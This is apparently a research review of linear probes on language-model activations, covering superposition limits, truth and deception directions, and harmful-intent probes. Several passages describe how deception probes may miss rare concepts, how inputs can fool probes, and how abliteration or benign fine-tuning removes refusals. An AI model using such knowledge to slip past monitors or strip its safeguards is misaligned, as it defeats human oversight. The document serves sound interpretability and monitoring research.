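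4. Draw a line between every two concepts that interfere this much. Turán's theorem, which limits how many lines a graph can lack before it contains a large group with no lines at all, then implies at least 2km lines.
5. With 2km lines and m probes, some probe picks up more than ε/k from at least 2k other concepts. At least k of these push its reading in the same direction.
6. Activate those k concepts and leave the probe's own concept out. The reading should be close to 0, but it is off by more than ε.

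The last step requires all the interference to have the same sign. On a typical input the signs vary, so the total grows with √k instead of k. Vompa (2026) analyses this case in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*. For random directions and a fixed set of k active concepts, a width of (2k/ε²)·ln(2m/δ) keeps every reading within ε of its true value with probability at least 1 − δ, if there is no other noise. This width grows in proportion to k rather than k². For m = 1 million concepts, ε = ½ and δ = 1%, a width of 4,096 is enough for 26 active concepts, and the formula gives about 15,300 for 100.

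Ordinary text may be closer to Vompa's case, though real concepts do not occur together at random. The worst case matters more when someone is searching for inputs that fool a probe.

### Probes that point away from their concepts

The proof uses the overlaps between probes and concept directions, rather than those between the directions themselves, because a probe need not point along its own concept's direction. For example, suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the direction (1, 1), which are only 45° apart. The probes (1, −1) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "happy" still read both concepts perfectly, since each is perpendicular to the other concept's direction. Garg and colleagues construct large sets of linearly readable concepts whose directions are all nearly parallel. However, the "cat" probe is √2 times as long as the direction it reads, so it amplifies noise. If all directions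 and probes must have length 1 and the error must be tiny, each probe has to point almost along its own concept's direction, and the concepts' directions have to be almost perpendicular to each other.

Adding a bias and an increasing activation function to the probe doesn't remove the k² from the lower bound for present-or-absent concepts. The bias only shifts the threshold. The activation function never reverses the order of two scores, so if its output is positive exactly when the concept is present, a threshold on w·x alone would also detect the concept. Vompa points out that standard sparse autoencoders also read each concept this way, so they have the same limitation. Garg and colleagues leave two-layer decoders as an open question.

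### A rare safety concept

These results limit how many concepts can be readable at once, but they don't determine which ones fail. A model could represent deception in a dimension of its own, and a probe would then read it without interference, no matter how many concepts shared the layer's other dimensions.

Toy models suggest that networks represent rare concepts less distinctly. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained small networks to compress and restore lists of concepts, some more frequent than others. Under strong superposition, rare concepts tended to get shorter directions with larger overlaps than frequent ones did. Shi and colleagues describe another toy model, in which the most important concepts get their own dimensions, those of middling importance share dimensions, and the least important are dropped.

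If language models do the same, a linear probe could miss a concept such as "I am deceiving this user" when many other concepts are active, even though the concept is present in the activations. With 100 others active at width 4,096, writing the concept at 30% of the usual strength lowers the share of cases the probe catches, at a 1% false positive rate, from nearly 100% to 34%. This is an inference from theorems and toy models, and nobody appears to have shown it for a safety concept in a real model. It is less plausible for harmful intent in chat models, because developers train them to refuse harmful requests, which makes the concept important to the model's behaviour.

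Training can protect a probe by tilting it away from concepts that often interfere, as with the "cat" probe above, but only against interference that occurs in the training data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues illustrate the problem with three concepts in two dimensions. They trained a probe for concept 1 on inputs that combined concepts 1 and 2 or concepts 2 and 3, and it failed when 1 and 3 appeared together. In larger simulations with up to 500 concepts, linear probes got 83% of new combinations right. A non-linear method that learned the directions from data got 92%, and one that was given the true directions got about 97%.

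On real activations, the non-linear method has almost no advantage. Across eight text-classification datasets, it averaged 95.79% on Gemma-2-2B, while linear probes averaged 95.62%. This is evidence against the idea that linear probes generally miss a lot, but the datasets covered common concepts such as professions, news topics and programming languages, and the test texts came from the same sources as the training texts. According to Barin-Pacela and colleagues, no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text.

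A direct test would keep a deceptive statement fixed, surround it with more and more unrelated material, and check whether a linear decoder gets worse while a non-linear one reading the same token does not. The training data would need to include prompts with as much unrelated material, or interference could not be distinguished from the effect of unfamiliar text.

### Model width

If interference is the main obstacle, wider layers should help. Liu and colleagues treated each token as a concept in the output layers of four families of open models and found that the average squared overlap between token vectors fell roughly in inverse proportion to layer width, as the geometry predicts.

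In *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025) compared how well models of different widths separate descriptions of positive and negative emotions. Linear probes were clearly more accurate on emotions left out of training when the model had more than 2,000 dimensions. In a two-dimensional projection of the last layer, the two classes formed distinct clusters only in models with more than 3,000 dimensions. Teo and colleagues conclude that abstract concepts need a large activation space. But the wider models also had more parameters and often came from different families, so width may not have been the cause. Classes that overlap in a two-dimensional projection could also still be linearly separable in the full space.

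Two other studies vary model size more systematically. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 base models with up to a million labels per task. When the task was to judge whether factual statements are true, the error (1 − AUROC) of their all-layer probe fell from 0.18 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) to 0.056 on the largest (72 billion). The decline followed a power law, as it did for single-layer linear probes. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) instead reports a jump in Pythia models, where probes for pairings stated in the prompt were near chance at 160 and 410 million parameters, clearly better at one billion, and about the same at every larger size. Neither study isolates the effect of width, because larger models are also deeper and more capable.

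Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, come closer to doing so. They trained narrower copies of Pythia-410M, which has a width of 1,024, to imitate its outputs while keeping all 24 layers. Linear probes then read six concepts from the middle layer, averaged over all the tokens of a text:

| Concept | Original, width 1,024 | Copy, width 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 74.0% | 75.0% |
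| French | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| Contains code | 84.0% | 86.9% |
| Sports | 96.5% | 94.1% |
| Legal text | 97.8% | 97.4% |
| Medical text | 97.6% | 97.1% |

They estimate that the narrowest copy had room for only 3,446 of the original's 28,665 features, the finer-grained directions that a sparse autoencoder had found. They explain the result by a difference in scale. Hundreds of features indicate that a text is French, and a probe can detect French from the few that survive.

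The sparse autoencoder also found about 218 active features per token. If these features all had random directions and equal strength, a probe for any one of them at width 1,024 would catch only 44% of positives at a 1% false positive rate. The probes for French and medical text do much better, partly because such topics involve many features. Averaging over tokens also helps, because a topic persists through a text while much of the interference changes from word to word. Averaging would do little to help a probe detect a lie confined to one sentence.

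The results of Teo and colleagues and of Sarkar and Deka are therefore compatible. A width of 128 can be enough for broad topics, even if probes read subtler concepts better in large models. Large models may do better because wider layers reduce interference, or because small models never learn the subtler concepts. The distilled copies had a teacher that already represented the six topics, whereas the small models in the other studies had to learn everything from text. Researchers could separate the two explanations by repeating the distillation experiment with a subtle concept, such as knowing falsehood, and a teacher in which a probe can already read it.

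## Does a successful probe show that the model represents the concept linearly?

Sarkar and Deka's probes could tell French text from other text in a model only 128 numbers wide. Saying that the model "represents French linearly" can mean at least three things, and a successful probe is direct evidence for only one of them.

### Readable, dominant and used

| Version | Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
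| Readable | Some linear function of the activation predicts the concept | Accuracy on new examples, compared with suitable baselines |
| Dominant | The concept accounts for most of the variation in the activations | Predicting the activations from the concept |
| Used | Later computation depends on the concept's direction | Changing activations along the direction and seeing the output change as expected |

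The first and last match Lee and colleagues' distinction between forming a representation and using it. In their formal definition, a concept is readable if the average prediction error stays below a tolerance that the researcher sets.

If a concept dominates the activation, a probe can always read it, because nothing else in the activation is large enough to hide it. But a probe can also read a concept that makes up only a tiny part of the activation and that the model may never use.

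Lee and colleagues also describe a 2024 proof by Park and colleagues that the direction for reading a concept corresponds to the direction for steering with it, given a suitable way of measuring angles. The proof applies only to the final layer and to concepts defined by pairs of words, such as "king" and "queen".

### Why linear structure might arise

A language model's last step is linear. It scores each possible next token t by w_t·h, where h is the final activation and w_t is a fixed vector for that token. To make "king" more likely relative to "queen", the model must move h along w_king − w_queen. Any distinction that reliably changes the next word must therefore show up along some direction in the final activation. Lee and colleagues summarise an analysis by Jiang and colleagues (2024), which concluded that this output layer and the usual training loss together promote linear structure.

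This argument also covers only the final layer. Lee and colleagues point out that experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in middle layers and that most known non-linear representations come from the final layer, a pattern nobody has explained.

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, try to extend the argument to the inner layers. Attention also passes information through a fixed matrix, so it is a linear reader too. They prove that if a linear reader can decode a feature, the relevant information lies in the same subspace in every context. This follows because the reader computes w·h, so activations h that give the same reading in two contexts can differ only at right angles to w.

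The theorem is correct, but it assumes that the feature is linearly decodable, which is the question at issue. It also leaves out the MLPs, which take the same activations as input and are nonlinear.

In the same paper, Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the linear output layer. The model got about 95% of the validation problems right, but a linear probe on the MLP's input activations got only about 20% (guessing gets 1%). With some random seeds, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded. So activations read by a non-linear layer can have linear structure but don't need it. Since MLPs read every middle layer of an ordinary transformer, I take this as a reason to expect some exceptions to linear representation there.

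### Concepts that no output token names

When a model lies, its next word is one like "Yes", "No" or the name of a city, which could also appear in an honest reply. In the earlier model of lying, the output layer needs to read only the assertion a, not the belief b or the product ab, which represents the lie. The argument from the output layer is therefore a reason to expect a direction for what the model is about to assert, but not one for deception.

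Saurez and colleagues propose that running a word through the model gives the direction for its concept, so the activation for the token "France" should resemble the activation for "the country of the Eiffel Tower". When they tested this in LLaMA3-8B, class names matched descriptions of their own class better than those of other classes in 86% of attention heads for cartoon characters and 97.6% for animals. The word "lie" would presumably give a direction for text about lying, which is a different concept from deception, since an accurate news report about perjury is about lying but is honest.

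A better argument for abstract concepts is that they help to predict later words. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer toy transformer on data where true statements tended to appear together, as did false ones. Detecting that one statement is false therefore helps a model predict the next. The toy model first memorised individual facts, and much later began to separate true from false statements linearly, which lowered its loss. The paper also reports supporting evidence from pretrained language models.

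The same could hold for dishonest speakers. A character who has lied once in a story is more likely to lie again or dodge a question, so a model that tracks who has lied will predict the story better. This is a reason to expect models to represent a speaker's dishonesty in some way, though Ravfogel and colleagues studied truth, not deception. Frequency may also matter. Lee and colleagues cite a finding by Merullo and colleagues that linear relations emerge for pairs that often occur together in the training data, such as countries and capitals, but not for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. A language model's own strategic lies are probably rare in its pretraining text, so a linear representation of them may not emerge either.

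The theory makes a linear representation of deception plausible, but we need experiments to find out whether a given model has a deception direction.

### Why random features are enough for a probe

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a successful probe is weak evidence about how the network organises information, because a wide enough network with random weights would often pass the same test.

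Let the d entries of an activation be random functions of the input, ψ₁(x), …, ψ_d(x), from a network that nobody has trained. Assume that the concept z(x) is smooth enough to be a weighted average over all the random functions that the network could have drawn:

z(x) = average over ω of β(ω)ψ_ω(x),

where ω labels a function and β(ω) is its weight. The network contains only d of these functions. A probe can give each of them the weight β(ωᵢ)/d and add up the results, much as a pollster estimates a national average from d random people. The average squared error is at most

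K²B²/d,

where K is the largest value that a function takes and B is the typical size of the weights. For K = 1, B = 10 and d = 4,096, the error is at most 0.024. If the concept has a variance of 1, the probe explains at least 97.6% of it.

A readout from random features also works on new inputs of the same kind, unlike the chance separations that Cover counted, so good accuracy on a held-out test set doesn't rule it out. Control tasks with shuffled labels may not rule it out either, because a probe on an untrained network can fail on the shuffled labels and succeed on the real ones. Probing an untrained copy of the same network is a more relevant baseline. Marks used a similar baseline for the XOR probes by shuffling the model's weights.

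The argument threatens a deception probe less when B is large, and B grows as the concept varies more sharply with the input. An object's position in a picture varies gradually, but whether a reply is a lie can depend on one word many sentences earlier, so B could be enormous for deception. A random network of realistic width would then fail, and a probe's success on the trained model would be better evidence of learning, provided that the dataset offers no easier cue.

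### Three tests beyond probe accuracy

Kutluozen and colleagues define a strict standard, which they call a linear world model:

f(x) = W z(x) + μ + ε(x).

Here f(x) is the activation, z(x) lists the concepts (scaled to have unit variance and no correlation with one another), μ is a constant, and ε is the residual, which must be uncorrelated with z and small compared with Wz. This is the "dominant" version of the hypothesis for a chosen set of concepts. They propose three tests, and a network must do well on all three to meet the standard.

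Reverse prediction fits a linear map from the concepts to the activations. The share of the activations' variance that this map explains is called the reverse R². The usual probe gives the forward R², the share of the concept's variance that the activations explain. The two can differ greatly. In the earlier model of lying, with a lie direction of length 2σ and noise of standard deviation σ in each of 4,096 dimensions, a probe along the lie direction has an AUROC of 0.998. But the lie contributes a variance of 4σ² and the noise 4,096σ², so knowing whether a reply is a lie explains only about 0.1% of the activations' variance, even leaving out the variance from belief and assertion.

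A small reverse R² has to be compared with its maximum possible value, because r concepts can never explain more variance than the r largest principal components. (Principal components are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them.) If the topic of conversation adds a direction with variance 400σ² to the example, a single concept could explain at most 9% of the total variance. The lie explains about 1% of that maximum.

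Spectral concentration measures where the concepts fall in this ordering. It is computed by keeping only the r largest components, rescaling them to equal variance, and measuring how much of each component is a linear function of the concepts.

Transfer is more familiar: train the probe under one condition and test it under another in which the concept means the same thing.

High scores are necessary but not sufficient to show a linear world model. All three tests are linear, so a concept also scores low if the network encodes it faithfully but along a curve.

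### The simulation

To check that the tests work, Kutluozen and colleagues built a case in which they knew the answer. Two hidden numbers, drawn at random from a square, passed through 256 fixed random cosine functions and then through a small neural network. In one version the network kept its random initial weights. In the others they trained it, together with a linear readout, to recover the two numbers, with or without weight decay (a penalty on large weights). At a width of 1,024:

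| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Variance in top two components | R² outside the training region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | 99.6% | 1.00 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 | 80% | 1.00 |
| Untrained | 1.00 | about 0.2 | 25% | 0.89 |

The last column shows results for a probe fitted near the centre of the square and tested further out. Forward R² can't distinguish the three networks, and for the untrained one it was already close to 1 at a width of about 100. Reverse R² separates them clearly. In the network with weight decay, the activations lie almost exactly on a flat plane. In the untrained one, they lie on a curved surface, and the probe doesn't pick up the curvature.

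Spectral concentration distinguished the trained networks from the untrained one less well here. It was close to 1 for both trained networks, but it had also risen to 0.71 for the untrained one.

Weight decay plausibly has this effect because directions with little variance, like small margins, need large readout weights. Penalising those weights pushes the numbers into directions with more variance. In a language model, the same pressure would favour whatever the later layers read, but not a by-product that only an outside probe reads.

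### Vision models fall in between

Kutluozen and colleagues then tested pretrained image models. They drew 10,000 cartoon scenes in each of two visual styles, one under water and one in the Wild West, with four people and two animals whose positions they controlled. The concepts were the 12 position coordinates. For DINOv3-B/16, a vision transformer that learned from unlabelled images, the averages over both styles were:

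| Measure | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Forward R² | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse R² | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Reverse R² as a share of its ceiling | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation with true positions after a change of style | 0.46 | 0.10 |

An untrained network reached a forward R² of 0.66, which shows that random features are a concern in practice. Training still made a large difference, which is clearer in the reverse measures than in the forward one, but the trained network was far from a linear world model. All six vision transformers in the comparison scored higher on reverse R² than their untrained copies, by 0.145 to 0.235. On photographs of celebrities with 40 labelled attributes, two trained models reached 28% to 36% of the ceiling, compared with 7% to 11% without training.

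The probe worked better on the largest of the three DINOv3 models than on the smallest, but the positions were less dominant in the larger model's representations. Forward R² rose from 0.855 to 0.914, while reverse R² fell from 0.257 to 0.169. This may be because larger models represent more things besides the positions.

Reverse R² isn't a measure of quality either. On 3D Shapes, a set of pictures of single objects against plain backgrounds, reverse R² was 0.84 for the raw pixels, 0.67 for an untrained DINOv3 and 0.11 for the trained one. The labelled properties account for most of the pixels in these pictures, so a network that stays close to its input scores well without learning anything. The comparison can also depend on how the experimenter encodes the concepts. Across three simple benchmarks and two models, the sign of the difference between trained and untrained networks was the same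 under all three encodings in only four of six cases.

Kutluozen and colleagues did not test language models and leave that to future work. The reverse test would be easy to run for deception. With equal numbers of lies and honest replies, the reverse R² is the squared distance between the two class means divided by four times the total variance of the activations.

I would expect a low number on variance-based tests, but that wouldn't matter much for a monitor, which needs the concept to be readable but not dominant. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their variance-based tests undervalue concepts in sparse, faint or superposed directions. They consider transfer better at detecting those concepts, and it is also the test that resembles deployment.

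### Moving a truth direction

Testing whether the model uses a linear representation requires interventions. The best-known ones for truth are in Marks and Tegmark (2023), *The Geometry of Truth*. They trained probes on simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and then tried to change how LLaMA-2 classified statements about the meanings of Spanish words. The prompt gave two labelled examples and asked whether a third statement was TRUE or FALSE. They added the probe's direction to the activations at the end of the third statement, or subtracted it, in a few layers. They scaled the direction so that adding it to the average activation for false statements gave the same probe output as the average activation for true statements.

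A score of 0 means that the intervention did nothing. A score of 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did genuinely true ones, or the reverse:

| Training data | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
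| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The city directions worked on Spanish vocabulary, so they captured something more general than geography. Logistic regression and the difference of means classified the Spanish statements with very similar accuracy, but in the 13-billion-parameter model the difference of means moved the answers about twice as far. Marks and Tegmark explain that logistic regression tilts its direction away from features that overlap with truth, as the "cat" probe did in the last section. The tilted direction separates true statements from false ones well but is a poor guide to what the model responds to. Probe accuracy therefore can't show which of two directions affects the model more.

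The probes in the bottom rows learned from text with no factual content, which ended in either a likely or an unlikely token. They were generally poor at classifying truth, but their difference of means still moved the smaller model's answers more than half of the way. In the Spanish statements, truth and the probability of the text correlate at 0.95, so some of the effect of the truth directions may come from plausibility. The city direction had a larger effect, which suggests that plausibility doesn't explain all of it.

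Marks and Tegmark explicitly exclude deception from their scope. Their experiment shows that a direction can change a model's answer when someone asks whether a statement is true. It does not show whether the model uses that direction when it deliberately outputs something false.

### Removing a truth direction

Adding a direction to a model's activations shows that it can influence the output, while removing it, as in amnesic probing, tests whether the model depends on it. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models labeled as true 41% to 89% of the falsehoods that people believed in 1500, compared with 3% to 6% at baseline. Under the persona, truth probes also scored these falsehoods as more true.

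Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect by only 0 to 13%, whereas it should have undone most of the effect if the answers had depended on those directions. Another probe, at the position where the model produces its answer, correlated with the answer at 0.82 to 0.94 but accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. Ghosh concludes that the persona acts through some other feature at that position. He is fairly confident of the effect but less certain of the mechanism.

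As usual with amnesic probing, the same information may survive elsewhere in the activations. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026; not the Jiang of the 2024 analysis) tested this on small sequence models that tracked, for example, how deeply brackets were nested. Jiang removed the direction that a logistic-regression probe had found, then trained a new probe on what remained. In one transformer, probe accuracy was 1.000 both before and after the removal.

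A two-dimensional case shows how this can happen. Suppose a layer stores the same bit y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe uses the first copy. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y), and a new probe reads the bit from the second copy. If the model also uses the second copy, its behaviour won't change, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the model does not use the bit.

Jiang then removed directions one after another until no linear probe could do better than chance. Removing all of these directions reduced two pretrained models' relative accuracy by 71% and 89%, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%. Some of the representations that had seemed irrelevant after a single removal accounted for most of the models' performance on the task.

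How far this objection applies to the persona result depends on how the removed directions were found. Removing the difference of class means gives both classes the same mean, so by the equal-means theorem, a linear probe retrained in the usual way would find nothing. In the example, that direction is (1, 1), and removing it deletes both copies. Removing a direction found by logistic regression doesn't guarantee this. Even removing the difference of means erases the concept only for the data used to compute the means, and a persona may shift them. Training a new probe on the persona prompts after the removal would settle whether the objection applies. If that probe failed and the answers still followed the persona, Ghosh's conclusion would be much better supported.

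### Which parts of a probe matter to the model

A probe can also mix features that the model uses with features that it ignores. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) analyzed a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder that split the activations of layer 20 into 16,384 features. They ranked these features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and separately by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to small changes in them. Only about 12% of the top features were the same in both rankings, though that is far more than chance would produce.

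They then deleted features and counted how many answers flipped. Deleting 16 features that ranked high in both rankings flipped 13% of the answers, and deleting 54 flipped 27%. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. The probe-only features had a larger effect on the probe's score.

Part of this gap arises because the shared features are defined as ones to which the answer is sensitive. The gap also shrank to 12.2% against 8.5% when features chosen on one half of the data were tested on the other half. The result still shows that a feature's weight in a probe is a poor guide to its influence on the model. The deletion also did not make the model honest. In a run on 800 statements, it changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", so it pushed the model towards saying "False" regardless of the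 facts.

### Directions that steer without being readable

Nadaf looked for the opposite mismatch, where a direction controls behaviour but a decoder can't find the corresponding answer. The directions were function vectors, each computed for a task such as "give the antonym". Nadaf took the average activation on prompts with solved examples and subtracted the average on prompts without them. Adding the resulting vector to the activations on a new prompt can make the model perform the task without examples.

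The decoder applied the model's own output layer to activations from the middle of the network. Across 12 word tasks and six models, steering worked but this decoder failed at every layer in 10 of 72 cases, while the decoder worked and steering failed in only 3. Small neural networks trained as probes recovered the answer in 5 of the 10 cases, but no decoder Nadaf tried could recover it in the other 5.

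These cases have plausible explanations. Nadaf counted steering as successful when it produced the right answer more than 10% of the time, and ran the decoders on unsteered prompts, where the model may not have been computing the answer at all. Function vectors also seem to encode an instruction rather than an answer. Even those that steered with over 90% accuracy gave incoherent lists of words when Nadaf passed them through the output layer, and they worked best at layers 2 to 8, about 20 layers before answers became readable.

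Something similar could happen with deception. A direction that makes a model lie might encode an instruction such as "play this character", while a probe detects a property of the finished statement. The direction that induces lying may therefore be no use for detecting lies, and steering with a successful probe's direction may not stop the model from lying.

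## Is harmful intent linearly decodable?

Most experiments on harmful intent test whether a probe can detect it, not whether the model uses the direction the probe finds. Probes are almost perfect on the usual datasets but do worse when the harmless prompts also sound dangerous, which suggests that the near-perfect results are partly due to the datasets.

### Results on standard datasets

Llorente-Saguer provides the broadest evidence that harmful intent is linearly decodable, covering 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters from four families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3). Each family includes a base model trained only to predict text, a chat model, and an "abliterated" copy of the chat model, edited so that it no longer refuses requests.

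The best linear probes had a mean AUROC of 0.982 and caught 79.7% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. Classifying by the difference of class means gave a similar AUROC (0.975) but caught only 70.6%. Although all the harmful training prompts came from AdvBench, the probes also separated harmful prompts in HarmBench and JailbreakBench from ordinary instructions, with AUROCs of 0.961 and 0.962. Results were similar for larger Qwen3.5 models, up to nine billion parameters.

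Two classifiers that read the prompt's text did better than the probes on the same test. Llama Guard 3 caught 93.2% of harmful prompts and WildGuard caught 99.6%. Both are language models several times the size of the ones Llorente-Saguer probed. Having the probes read the last token of prompts in chat format raised their catch rate to 90.8% on the four chat models, close to Llama Guard 3's rate.

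### Recognising harm without refusing

Chat models refuse most harmful requests, so a probe that seems to detect harm might only detect that the model is about to refuse. To distinguish harm from refusal, researchers need models that no longer refuse harmful requests.

Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal in chat models depends on a single direction. Abliteration edits the weights so that no layer can write along this direction, so a probe that depended on it should fail on an abliterated model. But when Llorente-Saguer trained new probes on abliterated models, their AUROCs were within 0.007 of those for the matching chat models (the paper's abstract gives 0.003, but the per-model gaps are slightly larger). The catch rate varied more, falling from 83% to 72% in Qwen2.5, though the error margins are wide.

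Training a chat model further on harmless data, such as general instructions, can weaken its refusals. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 versions of eight chat models this way, and 84 of those versions complied with harmful requests noticeably more often than the original models did. One version of Ministral 8B complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

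Probes trained on the original models and applied unchanged to the new versions had an AUROC of at least 0.9987 in all 138 at the last token of the request. After the request, the chat template adds a few fixed tokens that open the model's turn, and the model computes the first token of its answer at the last of these. At this position, in the versions with weakened refusals, the separation between harmful and harmless requests fell to a median of 38% of its original size. The original threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests there, compared with at most 3% at the end of the request.

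This fits a 2025 finding by Zhao and colleagues that chat models encode harmfulness at the end of the request and refusal at the end of the chat template. A model can therefore still encode that a request is harmful after it has stopped refusing such requests.

However, these experiments only show that the signal the probe detects survives the loss of refusal. A probe that had learned to recognise AdvBench's writing style would still work, because neither kind of editing changes the prompts. Cao and colleagues partly address this with requests from sources that were not in the probes' training data. In the versions with weakened refusals, the separation at the end of these requests kept a median of 84% of its original size, so most of the signal that carries over to new sources also survives.

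### Word and format cues

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested how much of probes' usual success comes from style. Their probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same sources as the training data. But a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was more than 95% accurate on most of the same dataset combinations.

Researchers then used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o also rephrased the prompts, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless, so the phrasing had caused most of the false alarms. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python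 process.

Some probes failed almost completely on new datasets. One probe for Llama 3.1 70B, trained to separate ForbiddenQuestions from the harmless instructions in Alpaca, flagged only 0.5% of the prompts in HarmBench. A likely reason is that it had learned to tell questions from instructions, since its harmful training examples were questions and its harmless ones were instructions. HarmBench consists mostly of instructions, so such a probe would classify nearly all of its prompts as harmless. Llorente-Saguer used instructions for both classes, which may be why those probes transferred better. Llorente-Saguer also measured transfer by AUROC, whereas Wang and colleagues measured accuracy at a fixed threshold.

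The bread prompts show that these probes learned the wrong concept, but the activations may still encode harm. Phrasing and harm were correlated in the training data, the same problem Jayabahu's truth probes had with allies. Training on both the bomb and bread versions would be a fairer test of whether harm itself is linearly decodable.

### Harmless prompts that sound harmful

XSTest comes close to that design. It contains 250 safe prompts, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", and 200 unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a person?"

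Llorente-Saguer used only the safe half of XSTest and compared it with harmful prompts from the other collections. The probes separated these supposedly difficult prompts from HarmBench better than they separated ordinary instructions from it (AUROC 0.979 against 0.961). This would be odd if the probes relied on harm alone. Format may have helped, because many XSTest prompts are short questions.

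In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each test used a kind of prompt that was absent from training, together with its unsafe counterparts. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, while the best text-only classifier, which counted short sequences of characters, reached 0.728. Shared vocabulary therefore hurt the text classifier much more than the probes.

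The advantage shrank on OR-Bench, which contains 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones. Probes trained on XSTest had AUROCs between 0.669 and 0.840 there, and the text classifier had 0.640. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts, but also 29% to 42% of the harmless ones. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so the false alarms came from the prompts sounding harmful. Some of the apparent errors may be labeling mistakes, since the labels come from the benchmark's own moderation process.

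Cao and colleagues found a similar drop. Their probes were almost perfect on the original sources, but with harmful requests from new sources, the AUROC was 0.83 to 0.96 against ordinary requests and 0.67 to 0.93 against the harmless but alarming requests in OR-Bench. They conclude that the near-perfect separation was partly due to the sources. Matching harmful and harmless requests from the original sources by length had not revealed this, because the AUROC was still at least 0.999.

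The probes' accuracy also depended on which token they read. At the end of the template, they flagged 97% to 99% of the new harmful requests, but also 47% to 83% of the harmless requests that sound alarming. At the end of the request, they flagged 1% to 6% of the harmless requests but caught 27% to 51% of the harmful ones. Chat models tend to refuse the alarming prompts in OR-Bench, so the false alarms at the end of the template fit the idea that activations there reflect refusal.

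Another way to rule out source cues is to take both classes from one new dataset. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) tested this with 400 unsafe and 400 safe prompts from Aegis 2.0, a safety dataset not used for training. Probes on four chat models had AUROCs between 0.873 and 0.886, compared with 0.607 for a classifier based on word frequencies.

| Test | Study | Probe AUROC | Text-only AUROC |
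|---|---|---|---|
| New prompts from the training sources | Llorente-Saguer | 0.99 | – |
| XSTest, same alarming words in both classes | Tsatsos | 0.88–0.93 | 0.73 |
| Aegis, both classes from one new source | Li and colleagues | 0.87–0.89 | 0.61 |
| OR-Bench, toxic against harmless but alarming | Tsatsos | 0.67–0.84 | 0.64 |
| New harmful sources against harmless but alarming | Cao and colleagues | 0.67–0.93 | – |

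The first row shows only that the datasets are separable, since a probe could get that score from harm, style or both. The XSTest and Aegis results are the best evidence for a separable concept, because the probes did far better than text classifiers trained on the same prompts. Beating a classifier that counts words shows that a probe uses words in context, but it might be detecting a dangerous topic rather than intent to do harm. The OR-Bench results suggest that the probes detect a mixture of the two. Because those results come from only 450 training prompts, they don't show how well a probe could do with more examples of the distinction.

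### More than one harm direction

Tsatsos also tested whether a probe keeps working when developers train a model further. Each base model had two successors, the developer's chat model and a "distilled" model trained on reasoning text written by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35° between a base model and its successors, but the unchanged probe's AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

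A rotation of this size reduces a probe's performance only slightly. If both classes form round Gaussian clouds of equal width, a probe that is off by an angle θ keeps cos θ of the separation between them. At 30° this is 87%, which lowers an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.87. The probes on the distilled models kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles. Part of the rotation may have been in directions that don't affect the probe's score.

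In the distilled models, directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", also rotated by similar amounts, so the rotation was not specific to harm.

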